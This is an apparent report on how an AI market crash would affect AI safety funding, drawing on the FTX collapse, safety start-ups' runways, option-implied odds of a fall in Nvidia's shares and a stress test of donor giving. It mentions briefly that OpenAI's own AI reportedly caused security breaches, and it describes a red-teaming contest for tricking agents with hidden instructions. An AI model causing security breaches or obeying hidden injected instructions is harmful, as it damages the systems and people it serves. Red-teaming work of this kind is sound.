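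Elizabeth had a harder time returning money. She had about $6,000 left when FTX failed, and the legal deadline for claiming it passed in November 2024. She later emailed the estate for months without a reply, and planned to give the money to a charity for hungry Americans instead. She chose a cause that FTX had shown no interest in, so that the theft wouldn't pay for anything FTX had wanted.

### Emergency help and the squeeze in 2023

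Other donors responded within days. Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, announced emergency funding on 13 November, according to the EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources*. Three days later, Open Philanthropy invited applications from the fund's former grantees in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism.

Open Philanthropy's call for applications covered people who had never received their money and people who had received it but wanted to set it aside. Open Philanthropy tried to keep the form short and let applicants reuse what they had already sent to the Future Fund. It promised to deal with urgent cases first but did not guarantee anyone a grant. It also declined to insure grantees against clawbacks. One reader pointed out that insurance might encourage the FTX estate to sue, since the estate would know a rich funder would cover any clawbacks.

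Stern, who worked on the programme, explained that large donors could contribute to Open Philanthropy's effort or ask to see applications that interested them. Open Philanthropy extended the deadline from January to June 2023. It is unclear how much it gave in total. A reader asked on the announcement page five months later how many grants the programme had made, but nobody replied.

Readers also disagreed about how much Open Philanthropy should do. Some argued that it should spend much more for a year or so, because the projects had lost their money but still had their people and ideas. Others replied that a grant from FTX didn't prove a project was good, and suggested three months of "exit" funding for projects that fell short. The sceptics were right to question quality, since the fund had approved many regrants in three days. But exit funding would have been cheap. If the $20m of AI grants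 made by mid-2022 covered a year's work on average, extending all of them by three months would have cost about $5m.

Open Philanthropy paused most new grants but promised to honour its existing commitments and prevent harmful disruption to its core grantees. By early 2023 it had lifted the pause but kept the higher standard for funding. About 55% of its own recent grants met that standard. If the Future Fund's $30m of AI commitments had met it at the same rate, roughly $13.5m would have failed. The true figure was probably higher, because the Future Fund had chosen its grants more quickly.

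Applicants whom Open Philanthropy turned down had few other funders to approach. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individual researchers and new projects, ran short of money in 2023, when people who had relied on FTX's regrantors most needed it. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $33m that year, about as much as FTX had committed to AI safety, but it also had its usual applicants to consider.

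Nobody appears to have counted the projects that closed. The public record is also biased towards survivors, because a group that is still operating can explain what happened on its website, while a researcher who took a job in another field usually doesn't announce it.

Berger gave an economic reason for other donors to give more to a field that has just lost a large funder. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that when a field's funding falls by 1%, the best remaining use of a dollar becomes about 1% more valuable, because good projects go unfunded. On that assumption, losing more than half of the expected money should make the next dollar more than twice as valuable. This encouraged Open Philanthropy to favour catastrophic risks over global health when it reviewed its budget, even though its own assets had shrunk. The same reasoning would apply in an AI crash, but only donors who still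 had money could act on it.

### Which groups coped

ARC could set aside its whole grant because it had not spent most of the money and had other supporters who were happy to cover the shortfall. It acknowledged that the decision would be harder for groups that had spent their grants on projects they would never otherwise have started. If ARC had spent the $1.25m on salaries, it might have had to lay people off to follow the same principle.

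The Center for AI Safety also had funding from Open Philanthropy. In 2023, while FTX's administrators were still looking into the center's FTX grants, it published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI that many leading researchers signed. Longview Philanthropy had received about $15m from FTX, according to Elizabeth, partly to make its own grants. Longview advises many wealthy donors and has since become one of the field's larger funders.

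Elizabeth stopped work on her FTX project as soon as she heard that the exchange was in trouble. She often had several clients at once and sometimes had none, so she kept ample savings. Although her income was less secure than an employee's, she had always planned for losing clients, so she coped better than the acquaintance who had moved abroad.

### What became of the Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried invested $500m in Anthropic in 2021, when the company was worth $3.4bn, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). New investment gradually diluted FTX's stake from 13.5% to about 8%. The administrators sold about $884m of shares in March 2024 and the remaining $452m in June, as BeInCrypto's *SBF Sold Too Early* reports. The total of about $1.34bn was 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

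Those shares would have been worth about $35bn at the price range Anthropic proposed for its listing in November 2026, according to Grigera Naón. That is 26 times the sale price and about 19 years of external AI safety funding at the level expected for 2026. The buyers included the Ford Foundation, an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala, and the trading firm Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried once worked.

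One buyer's account implies an even larger gain. The Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani bought $50m of the shares and now values them at $3bn, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. If every buyer had done as well, the whole stake would be worth about $80bn. He may have bought more shares since, or one of the two estimates may be wrong.

The administrators had good reason not to wait, because they were working for customers who had already been without their money for over a year, and an AI start-up's shares could have become worthless. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the estate expected to repay customers in full, partly because of the sale. Full repayment meant the value of their accounts in November 2022. Elizabeth put the expected repayment at about 120% of that value, but the price of bitcoin had risen roughly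 sixfold, so customers who had held bitcoin were still much worse off than if FTX had kept it safe.

None of the proceeds from the share sales were meant for safety research, and the later gains went to the new owners. Some safety groups were still paying money into the estate while the shares were being sold. ARC had said it might reconsider its repayment if customers were unexpectedly repaid in full. By February 2024 the estate expected to do that, but ARC returned its grant that year anyway.

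### What a market downturn would repeat

Better checks on donors mainly help against fraud. Checking Moskovitz's honesty, for example, would not help a grantee predict what Meta's shares will be worth next year. Effective Ventures made its checks more rigorous after FTX failed, and others could have found some warning signs before then. In comments on the Future Fund team's resignation letter, former employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm said that many staff had left in 2018 and that he had disregarded financial safeguards, though they disagreed about the details. Elizabeth had ignored a smaller warning when FTX wrongly told her that she didn't need to pay tax on her grant.

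Clawbacks would also be rare in an ordinary downturn. A donor whose fortune falls from $10bn to $5bn can still pay their debts, so grantees can keep what they have already received. The main exception would be a company that gave money away while insolvent. If an AI company went bankrupt because it couldn't pay for its computing contracts, its administrators might examine its grants from the previous two years, even if nobody had committed fraud. Downturns also tend to expose frauds that rising prices had hidden, as happened when cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022.

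Grantees would again suffer if they had spent money before receiving it. The person who moved abroad expecting FTX grants would have been in the same trouble if Bankman-Fried had lost his fortune honestly. A safety group that hires staff in 2027 because it expects gifts from Anthropic's employees takes a similar risk, although its present donors would probably honour their commitments and give it more warning.

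Having several funders protects grantees only if the money comes from different sources. FTX's hundred or so regrantors made separate decisions, so a researcher could win grants from two of them and also apply to Longview, which was spending FTX money too. This gave applicants more than one chance at a grant, but all the money depended on the same exchange. Safety groups now funded by Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons are partly in the same position because Moskovitz supports all three.

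A downturn would probably reduce each grantee's funding less, and more slowly, than FTX's collapse did, but it could affect many more donors at once. In 2022 Open Philanthropy still had enough money, despite its own losses, to invite FTX's grantees to apply. After a crash in AI shares, a group that lost one donor might find that other donors were cutting back too.

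## Safety companies funded by investors

Safety start-ups funded by investors depend on selling new shares, so a donor's losses would barely affect them. The amounts they raise are large for the field. Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, raised $150m in February 2026, equal to about a quarter of what all the funders in Manifund's table together gave in 2025.

### What the companies do

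Goodfire sells interpretability tools, which help customers trace and alter the activity of a model's artificial neurons. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) explains that tens of thousands of these neurons can take part in a single response, so even a model's makers can't easily say why it gave a particular answer. The company first raised $7m, then $50m in a round that included Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. It later raised $150m at a valuation of $1.25bn.

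Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, began by researching how to align AI systems with their developers' intentions. In 2023 it turned towards building AI whose reasoning people could follow and released a transcription product. Its early backers included Sam Bankman-Fried.

Testing firms such as Gray Swan, Irregular and Haize Labs attack models to find their weaknesses, often before release. Security firms such as Lakera and HiddenLayer mostly protect AI systems that ordinary businesses already use. Much of their work is closer to cybersecurity than to AI safety research.

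| Company | Notable round or sale | Valuation or price |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $150m, February 2026 | $1.25bn |
| Irregular | $80m, September 2025 | Reportedly $450m |
| Haize Labs | Early funding, 2024 | Reportedly about $100m |
| HiddenLayer | $100m, September 2026 | No figure |
| Lakera | Sold to the security company Check Point, 2025 | Reportedly about $300m |
| Safe Superintelligence | $5bn from Nvidia, July 2026 (reported) | $32bn in 2025 |

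Few of these companies publish their revenue. Irregular's annual revenue was reportedly in the millions of dollars in 2025, which is small next to its $450m valuation, so its investors were paying mainly for expected growth.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, promises to build safe superintelligent AI and has no revenue. The Decoder reported that investors put in $2bn at a $32bn valuation without seeing a product. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites a PitchBook estimate that the company had raised $7bn before Nvidia's latest investment, and found 33 people listing it as their employer on LinkedIn. Nvidia's investment is a further $5bn, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元*. That is about $150m per listed employee, so most of it must be meant for computing power. The company says the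 deal will let it expand its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

Alphabet and Nvidia both invested in Safe Superintelligence in 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Nvidia makes the processors that Safe Superintelligence will use, so some of the investment will presumably return to Nvidia as sales. In an AI slump, Nvidia would have less money to invest and less reason to expect such a customer to grow. Alphabet is also heavily committed to AI.

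Safe Superintelligence keeps its research secret, so outsiders can't tell how much safety research would disappear if it failed. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested in August that the company might be close to releasing a product. Until it publishes something, other researchers would lose little if it closed, except a possible employer.

### Runway

A company's runway is its cash divided by its monthly net spending (spending minus revenue). A company with $30m in cash and net spending of $1.5m a month can last 20 months. If it loses a third of its revenue, how much its runway shortens depends on how much revenue it had.

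| Monthly revenue | Monthly costs | Runway before | Runway after losing a third of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5m | 20 months | 20 months |
| $0.9m | $2.4m | 20 months | 16.7 months |
| $1.5m | $3.0m | 20 months | 15 months |
| $3.0m | $4.5m | 20 months | 12 months |

All four companies look equally safe at first. The one with the most customers is hit hardest because it has hired people in the expectation that those customers will keep paying. (It also has the most to show a new investor, if it can find one.)

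The usable runway is shorter than the figures in the table. Raising a round can easily take six months, and a company with three months of cash left has little bargaining power. A company with 15 months of cash may therefore need to start raising in about six months.

Venture capital funds would still have money to invest after a pullback, because their own backers have usually promised it years in advance. But fund managers would keep more of it for companies they have already invested in and make fewer new investments. Corporate investors can simply stop investing. There was no sign of a slowdown in the week after AI shares fell sharply in November 2026. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) lists 30 deals worth $9.5bn in the week to 5 December. But the investors had probably agreed terms weeks earlier, so it is too soon to tell whether the fall in share prices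 has reduced investment.

### What a company short of cash can do

The company could sell shares at a lower price than last time, which investors call a down round. Suppose it needs $40m. If investors value the existing business at $400m, they get about 9% of the company for their money. If they value it at $100m, they get about 29%, and the researchers who hold shares are left with a smaller stake in a less valuable company.

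Those researchers' shares may already be worth less than they look. Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If investors have put in $140m on those terms and the company sells for $120m, the staff get nothing for their shares. An AI company could then hire them away with a modest offer.

Cutting costs extends a company's runway faster. The company in the third row of the table now earns $1m a month and spends $3m. If it cuts costs by a quarter, its net spending falls from $2m to $1.25m a month and its runway grows from 15 months to 24. But it still needs people to serve its customers, so the whole cut may fall on research. If research accounts for half of its costs, that would halve the research budget. In 2008, managers at established companies that were short of credit made much the same choice, cutting research and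 sparing product development.

A safety company could also sell something customers already want. This has kept many start-ups alive, but it would pull the company towards filters, monitoring and compliance reports. Goodfire has some choice in what it sells. It has worked with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to interpret AI models trained on DNA, and hopes this could reveal new signs of disease. That work could help pay for general interpretability tools.

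The last choice is to sell the whole company, quite possibly to an AI company. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, over four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff tried to understand how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches that summer. OpenAI was also in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

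A sale could give Goodfire's researchers more computing power and access to better models. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors of OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, Goodfire would no longer be independent of the company it assesses, and rival developers might stop sharing sensitive information with it. In a downturn, OpenAI could buy Goodfire for much less, and Goodfire would find it harder to refuse.

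### What happened in 2001 and 2022

The last two big pullbacks differed greatly in depth. The table's investment totals come from the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, and its data partners. For the earlier pullback, the figures on down rounds come from the law firm Fenwick & West and those on dot-com closures from Webmergers. For the later one, both sets of figures come from Carta, which manages share records for start-ups.

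| | 2000–03 | 2021–23 |
|---|---|---|
| US venture investment | From about $105bn to $20bn, down 81% | From about $345bn to $170bn, down 51% |
| Down rounds | Roughly two-thirds of Silicon Valley rounds in late 2002 | About a fifth of rounds in 2023 |
| Closures | 537 internet companies in 2001, up from 225 in 2000 | 770 start-ups in 2023, up from 467 in 2022 |

(The closure counts cover only the companies that each organisation followed, so they can't be compared with each other.)

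In the first of these crashes, investment fell from $105bn to about $41bn in one year, and to $22bn in 2002. A company that raised enough cash for 20 months in March 2000 would have needed more in November 2001, with two years of low investment still ahead. Even a well-run company would have had to halve its costs or find customers quickly.

The 2022 pullback was milder and largely missed AI. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, found that investment in AI start-ups rose about 9% in 2023, to nearly $50bn, while investment in all start-ups worldwide fell 38%. Several safety companies in the table raised their first money during or soon after that slump, because investors were moving into AI from other industries. They couldn't expect the same help if investors were leaving AI. The crash of 2000, which began among internet and telecoms companies, is a better guide to that case.

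### Customers who would be in trouble too

Testing firms could lose customers and investors at the same time. Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the start-up Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for people who could trick AI agents with hidden instructions. If a testing firm gets two-thirds of its revenue from AI companies and they halve their orders, it loses a third of its revenue. In the earlier example, that would shorten its runway by three to eight months.

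The danger is probably smaller for firms that sell to the largest AI companies. Anthropic has ample cash, Google and Meta have other businesses, and a few million dollars of testing is a tiny part of their budgets. Attacks by AI agents have also made outside tests harder to drop. AI start-ups are riskier customers, because they may be running out of venture money themselves. Having ten of them as customers gives a safety company little protection if all ten need new funding in the same quarter.

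Lightspeed led Goodfire's first round and Menlo Ventures led its second, and both firms have also invested heavily in Anthropic. While Anthropic's share price is high, the firms' own backers have a good reason to trust them with more money, which they would lose in a crash. The two firms might still support Goodfire then, but many other companies would also be asking them for help.

### Does security spending survive a recession?

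Companies that sell security can reasonably answer that attacks and legal duties continue in bad years. Sales during the 2009 recession support this argument. According to the research firm Gartner, security software sales grew 9%, from about $13.5bn in 2008 to $14.7bn in 2009, while total spending on information technology fell by about 5%. Growth had been nearly 19% the year before, so the recession slowed security firms' growth, but most customers kept paying.

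Investors pulled back in the next slump, even though Gartner expected spending on security to grow by about 11% in 2023. By Crunchbase's count, venture investment in security start-ups fell 64%, from about $23bn in 2021 to $8.2bn in 2023. American venture investment as a whole fell 51%. Investors had paid prices in 2021 that even good sales growth couldn't justify. Lacework, a cloud security company, was valued at $8.3bn in 2021, and a competitor bought it in 2024 for about $150m.

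Steady demand therefore helps a company close to covering its costs much more than one that needs another funding round. A security company earning $2.8m a month and spending $3m, for example, could break even with a small spending cut. Irregular, Goodfire and most of their peers have probably raised far more than they earn, which is normal for young companies but leaves them dependent on what investors think of AI.

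AI security companies also face a risk that ordinary security companies don't, because their customers can stop using the technology being protected. A bank has to protect its payment systems in a recession because it can't stop taking payments, but it can cancel a disappointing AI agent and then no longer needs to protect it. Arghire (2026) reports in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* that HiddenLayer raised the money partly to secure AI coding agents. The company's sales should hold up well if only AI share prices fall and businesses keep using the agents, but would suffer if the agents stopped being worth the money.

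### Investors who care about safety

A few investors want safety companies to succeed for reasons besides profit, and might keep investing when others stop. Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies that aim to make AI safer, joined both Goodfire's first round and its $150m round, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. But ordinary venture firms led all three of Goodfire's rounds. The lead investor usually negotiates the price and puts in the largest share, and without one, smaller investors often have no round to join.

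Most mission-driven investors are too small to take over that role. Halcyon Futures' usual limit of $5m would fund a company with net spending of $2m a month for ten weeks. BlueDot Impact has provided tens of thousands of pounds to help people start safety companies, which can pay a founder for a few months but not support an established team.

Coefficient Giving is the exception. It invests in such companies and by default donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to a statement from the foundation cited by Manifund, these investments should total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. A total of $300m could cover a year's net spending at about 12 companies that each lose $2m a month. Alternatively, it could replace the latest funding rounds of Goodfire and HiddenLayer, with $50m left over. It would meet only a small part of Safe Superintelligence's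 funding needs.

Coefficient plans to invest this money whether or not the market falls, and may have spent much of it by the time a slump comes, so it isn't a reserve for a crisis. Coefficient would also have to choose between rescuing companies and making grants to nonprofits, and grants remain its main way of giving. A dollar invested in a company with paying customers may support more research than a dollar granted, because customers cover part of the cost. But if the customers mostly want a filter that stops chatbots from being rude, the grant is probably a better use of the money.

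If the market fell, an investor who still had cash could buy a larger share of a safety company for the same money. An investment of $20m buys about 2% of a company valued at $1bn before the investment, but 20% of one valued at $80m. A 20% stake might be enough to insist that the company keep its research team or publish its results. The other shareholders could still sell to an AI company later unless the investor had also obtained a veto.

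Coefficient could also let a company fail and pay its best researchers to carry on elsewhere. Its Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new safety organisations, offers sums similar to venture rounds, from $200,000 for an idea to more than $200m for a large organisation. The programme is open only to work on catastrophic risks, so a filter like Lakera's probably wouldn't qualify, but a dozen interpretability researchers from a bankrupt start-up might. The researchers would lose their old company's software and perhaps its contracts, which creditors could sell.

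## How far the losses would coincide, and what money would remain

Safety groups and researchers who lose one source of money can turn to another only if it hasn't shrunk too. In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that an AI crash might shrink most sources at once.

Todd pointed out that many safety donors held assets that move with AI shares, such as Good Ventures' remaining stake in Meta and other donors' stakes in Anthropic. He thought AI shares would probably crash when other shares and speculative assets such as cryptocurrency were also falling, so donors' capital might halve. He expected funding to tighten noticeably as a result, though probably less than in 2023, after FTX failed.

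Todd thought such a crash might start if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year. AI shares fell on 4 December 2026 after a report that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). But there was also bad news about Nvidia that day, including a report that it would file its quarterly accounts late.

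### The chance that Nvidia's shares halve

Todd estimated from option prices that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it pays out if the share falls far enough. Traders pay more for options on shares that they expect to swing widely, and a standard formula converts the option's price into a measure of those expected swings, called implied volatility. Todd gave Nvidia's implied volatility as about 60%.

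Some readers thought option prices implied a much lower chance. One looked up puts that would pay out if Nvidia fell below $450, roughly half its price at the time, and found a delta of about 5%. Delta is the change in an option's price when the share price moves by $1, and traders often use it as a rough estimate of the probability that the option will pay out. Another reader distrusted the free website behind some of the figures and gave Bloomberg's implied volatility for these puts, about 51%.

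The two estimates are closer than they look, because a put's delta understates the chance that a volatile share will halve within a year. In the Black–Scholes formula, that chance is N(−d₂), where N is the cumulative normal distribution, d₂ = (ln 2 + r − σ²/2)/σ, σ is the implied volatility and r is the interest rate. The size of the put's delta is N(−d₁), where d₁ = d₂ + σ. With a volatility of 51% and an interest rate of 5%, delta is about 4%, but the chance of a halving is about 11%.

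The price of the puts, about $13, also suggests that 5% was too low. If the chance of a payout were 5%, the average payout would have to be $260 to justify that price, so Nvidia's share price would have to average $190 whenever it fell below $450. With an 11% chance, the average payout would be about $118, which is much more believable. Investors pay extra for insurance against crashes, so the true chance in 2024 was probably a little below 11%.

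More recent option prices cover shorter periods. The News International's *Nvidia shares face $280B swing after earnings, Options show* (2026) reports that, in August 2026, options implied a move of about 5.4% in either direction in Nvidia's shares after its results. The VIX, which measures the swings that traders expect in the S&P 500 over the next month, doubled in a week to 38.5 in November, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*. Neither figure gives a yearly chance for Nvidia, but the formula above gives about 11% if Nvidia's implied volatility is 50%, 17% at 60% and 24% at 70%. After the autumn's swings, that whole range seems plausible.

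### What fell together in 2022 and 2026

Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% in about six weeks in autumn 2026, then rose 30% in one day when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). The table compares that fall with calendar year 2022.

| Asset | Fall in 2022 | Fall from 6 October to 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
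| Nvidia | 50% | 47.5% |
| Meta | 64% | No figure |
| Bitcoin | 64% | No figure |
| Nasdaq Composite | 33% | 17.9% |
| S&P 500 | 19% | 11.6% |

For every 10% that Nvidia lost, the S&P 500 lost about 4% in 2022 and 2.4% in 2026. A donor with a broad index fund would have avoided most of Nvidia's loss both times, even though Nvidia is a large part of the index.

The 2026 fall was narrower. On 20 November the S&P 500 lost 3.7%, but KSL reports that US government bonds, health care and consumer staples all rose. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) describes investors moving from technology into health care again on 2 December. Two days later, according to the Associated Press, more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, yet the index dropped 1.5% because the big AI companies did so badly. So far, Todd's expectation that other shares would fall with AI has been only partly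 right.

Interest rates could change that. Rising rates drove the 2022 slump, and bonds lost money along with shares. In December 2026 investors expected the US central bank to raise rates again, and the yield on ten-year government bonds was about 5%. A donor who had moved from AI shares into long-term bonds would be protected from a crash caused by disappointment with AI, but not from one caused by higher rates.

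Cryptocurrency has fallen with AI shares, as Todd expected. Bitcoin dropped below $80,000 in late October, on a day when AI shares also fell (Daodu, *Bitcoin Analysis*, 2026). By 4 December it had fallen about another 38%, to $49,581 (The Korea Times, *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024*, 2026). The financial advisory firm deVere Group called Bitcoin an "amplified bet on AI" (Gibson, *Bitcoin back on Nasdaq leash as AI stocks call the shots*, 2026).

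But cryptocurrency can also fall because AI is advancing. The Korea Times and the Express Tribune's *Bitcoin dips to $50,000 in a first since 2024* (2026) both attribute part of the December fall to fears that AI will weaken the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies. On 30 November, shares linked to cryptocurrency fell while Anthropic and the chip makers rose, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). A donor with both AI shares and cryptocurrency is therefore less diversified against a crash than they seem, and could lose money on the cryptocurrency even in an AI boom.

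This matters most for Jaan Tallinn, whose old pledge was to give 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price. Ether was at $1,550 on 4 December, so if the pledge were still running, it would require at most $31m for 2026, compared with $42m for 2024.

### Anthropic and the chip makers

Anthropic's shares haven't traded for long enough to calculate a meaningful correlation with other shares. The table shows five days from roughly their first two weeks of trading.

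| Date | Nvidia | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Down 14% | Down about 9% | Down 5.3% |
| 25 November | Down 3.8% | Up 1% | Down 0.6% |
| 30 November | Up | Up 15.9% | Up 1.5% |
| 2 December | Down 3% | Up nearly 1% | Down 0.5% |
| 4 December | Down about 8% | Down 5.5% early in the day | Down 2.4% |

Anthropic and Nvidia also fell sharply together on 24 November, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026). They moved in opposite directions only on the two calmer days, 25 November and 2 December. TMTPost's *美股收评* reports that on 2 December Anthropic rose for a fifth straight day, to a record close.

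The two companies' shares might diverge because Nvidia's chips are a cost to Anthropic, so a glut of chips would hurt Nvidia and help Anthropic. But if customers stopped paying for AI, both would suffer. Part of Anthropic's recovery may be temporary. Reuters cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year.

Bad news about one AI company can also spread to others. In a discussion of the essay *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, one reader argued that AI companies probably wouldn't fail together, because profits would move to the survivors. The essay's author replied that the whole industry relies on investors believing in future returns, so investors would lose faith in all the companies at once. The market's reaction to OpenAI's missed targets supports the author's argument. SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a 15% gain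 to a 7% loss within a day, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. But this evidence covers only share prices, and OpenAI's lost customers may well have gone to Anthropic.

### Money less tied to AI prices

Governments are the most obvious source of money that doesn't depend on AI shares, but they spend little on AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and does its own research, has had a budget of about £66m a year, or roughly $90m. Canada promised its AI safety institute C$50m over five years. The European Commission has offered contracts worth about €9m for outside help in assessing severe risks from AI. Together these come to about $100m a year, a twentieth of what outside donors expect to give in 2026.

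In America, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to study interpretability, control and robustness. Manifund reports that the programme's latest awards will be worth about $1.5m each over one year, so ten would cost about $15m.

Some public programmes also depend on private money. The backers of the UK institute's Alignment Project include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and AI companies. If those backers withdrew in a slump, the British government would have to make up the difference or shrink the project.

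Governments also cut budgets for political reasons. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute away from safety during a boom. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* said the US was "demolishing" the institute, which was an exaggeration, since it survived under a new name and now works on AI Forge. A crash would add financial pressure by reducing tax revenue. Todd also worried that people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists after a crash and find it harder to win political support. Public funding might therefore hold up at first and fall a year or two later.

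Older foundations have more money but other priorities. In 2025 ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, announced a joint programme called Humanity AI, worth $500m over five years, or an average of $100m a year. The programme covers democracy, education, work and culture, and only a little of the money is likely to reach AI safety research. Ford also bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares, so it too has some exposure to AI.

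The Astralis Foundation comes closest to an independent safety funder. It has well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and it refuses money from governments, major AI companies and those companies' employees. These safeguards limit donors' influence more than they limit exposure to the market, because someone who made a fortune on Nvidia shares or Bitcoin could still give, as long as they didn't work for a major AI company. The technology investor Jan Beckers is quoted on the foundation's website, although that doesn't prove he is a donor. Astralis hopes to give $100m in 2027, and the effect of a slump on that plan would depend partly on how many of its donors hold technology shares.

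### A stress test

The following calculation illustrates how much external funding might fall if AI assets lost 30%, 50% or 80% of their value and stayed down for about two years. It is not a forecast. It starts with the roughly $1.85bn that Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026 and adds $100m of public money.

| Source | Amount in 2026 | Fall in wealth for each 1% fall in AI assets | Pass-through |
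|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | $834m | 0.5% | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250m | 1% | 0 to 0.9 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $44m | 1% | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| All other donors | $724m | 0.5% | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Public bodies | $100m | None | None |

Moskovitz and Tuna's assets fell about as much as Nvidia in 2022, but the couple have diversified since. A broad share index fell about a quarter as much as Nvidia in autumn 2026. The table's 0.5% for the couple is a guess between those two ratios, and the same figure for other donors is an even rougher guess. The couple's pass-through is based on Open Philanthropy's response to the 2022 slump, and Tallinn's is based on how his giving has followed the price of ether.

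For the other donors, the range extends from cuts as small as the Ford Foundation's after 2000 to cuts as deep as the Packard Foundation's. The OpenAI Foundation could afford to make no cuts, but its board might still cut deeply, as Packard did. The table is based on the assumption that governments keep their budgets steady.

If AI assets fell by 50%, for example, Moskovitz and Tuna would lose 25% of their wealth. At a pass-through of 0.4, they would cut their giving by 10%, or $83m.

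| Source | Lost if AI assets fall 30% | Lost if they fall 50% | Lost if they fall 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | $50m–$88m | $83m–$146m | $133m–$234m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0–$68m | $0–$113m | $0–$180m |
| Jaan Tallinn | $5m–$9m | $9m–$15m | $14m–$25m |
| All other donors | $22m–$98m | $36m–$163m | $58m–$261m |
| Public bodies | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total (rounded) | $80m–$260m | $130m–$440m | $210m–$700m |
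| Share of external funding | 4%–13% | 7%–22% | 11%–36% |

Even after the largest loss in the table, Manifund's funders would give about twice as much as they did in 2025. But an 80% fall would probably mean AI revenue had collapsed too, and donors might then react more strongly than they did in the past. The calculation also leaves out safety start-ups, donations that safety groups expect but haven't received, and matching offers that fail when one donor withdraws.

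How far Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune would fall affects the total more than any other single assumption about donors, and outsiders don't know what the couple own. Suppose AI assets halve and the couple's pass-through is 0.55, the middle of its range. They would cut about $57m if their fortune fell a quarter as much as AI assets, and about $229m if it fell just as much.

Spending inside AI companies is even more uncertain. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent $750m a year on computing power for safety research, the total would be $2.25bn. If AI assets then halved and the companies' income fell by 25%, a proportional cut to this spending would remove about $560m, more than the largest loss of external funding in the same scenario. But the companies could also choose not to cut it at all. The decisions of a few managers could therefore affect safety funding more than those of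 all the donors combined.

### What would soften the losses

Donors could make up much of the lost money if they chose to. If the OpenAI Foundation's assets halved to about $84bn, it could replace the whole $440m that external funders might cut in that scenario by spending another 0.5% of what remained. But Manifund found only three publicly named staff working on the foundation's AI resilience programme. Safety groups also have no way to apply for its money, so a group running out of cash would need the foundation to find it in time.

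A crash could also make the remaining money go further by lowering computing prices and researchers' pay. Suppose a safety group spends $5m on computing and $5m on salaries. If computing prices fell by 40% and pay by 10%, the same work would cost $7.5m, so the group could absorb a 25% budget cut. A group that spends 90% of its budget on salaries and the rest on computing would save only 13%.

Whether computing gets cheaper depends on how much of it customers keep buying. A reader of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* explained that AI companies can cut training and research quickly, while data centres need years of use to pay for themselves. A slump could therefore leave cloud companies with far too many processors. The essay's author expected computing to stay cheap for at least three years, but feared that this would also help researchers invent more efficient kinds of AI. Safety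 groups would then be able to run experiments more cheaply, but the problem they are trying to solve would be harder.

Share prices can also fall while hardware stays scarce. Deutscher reported that during the November slump, memory prices were rising sharply and the chip maker Micron had already sold 75% of what it could make in 2027. Safety groups would have gained little from cheaper processors at that point.

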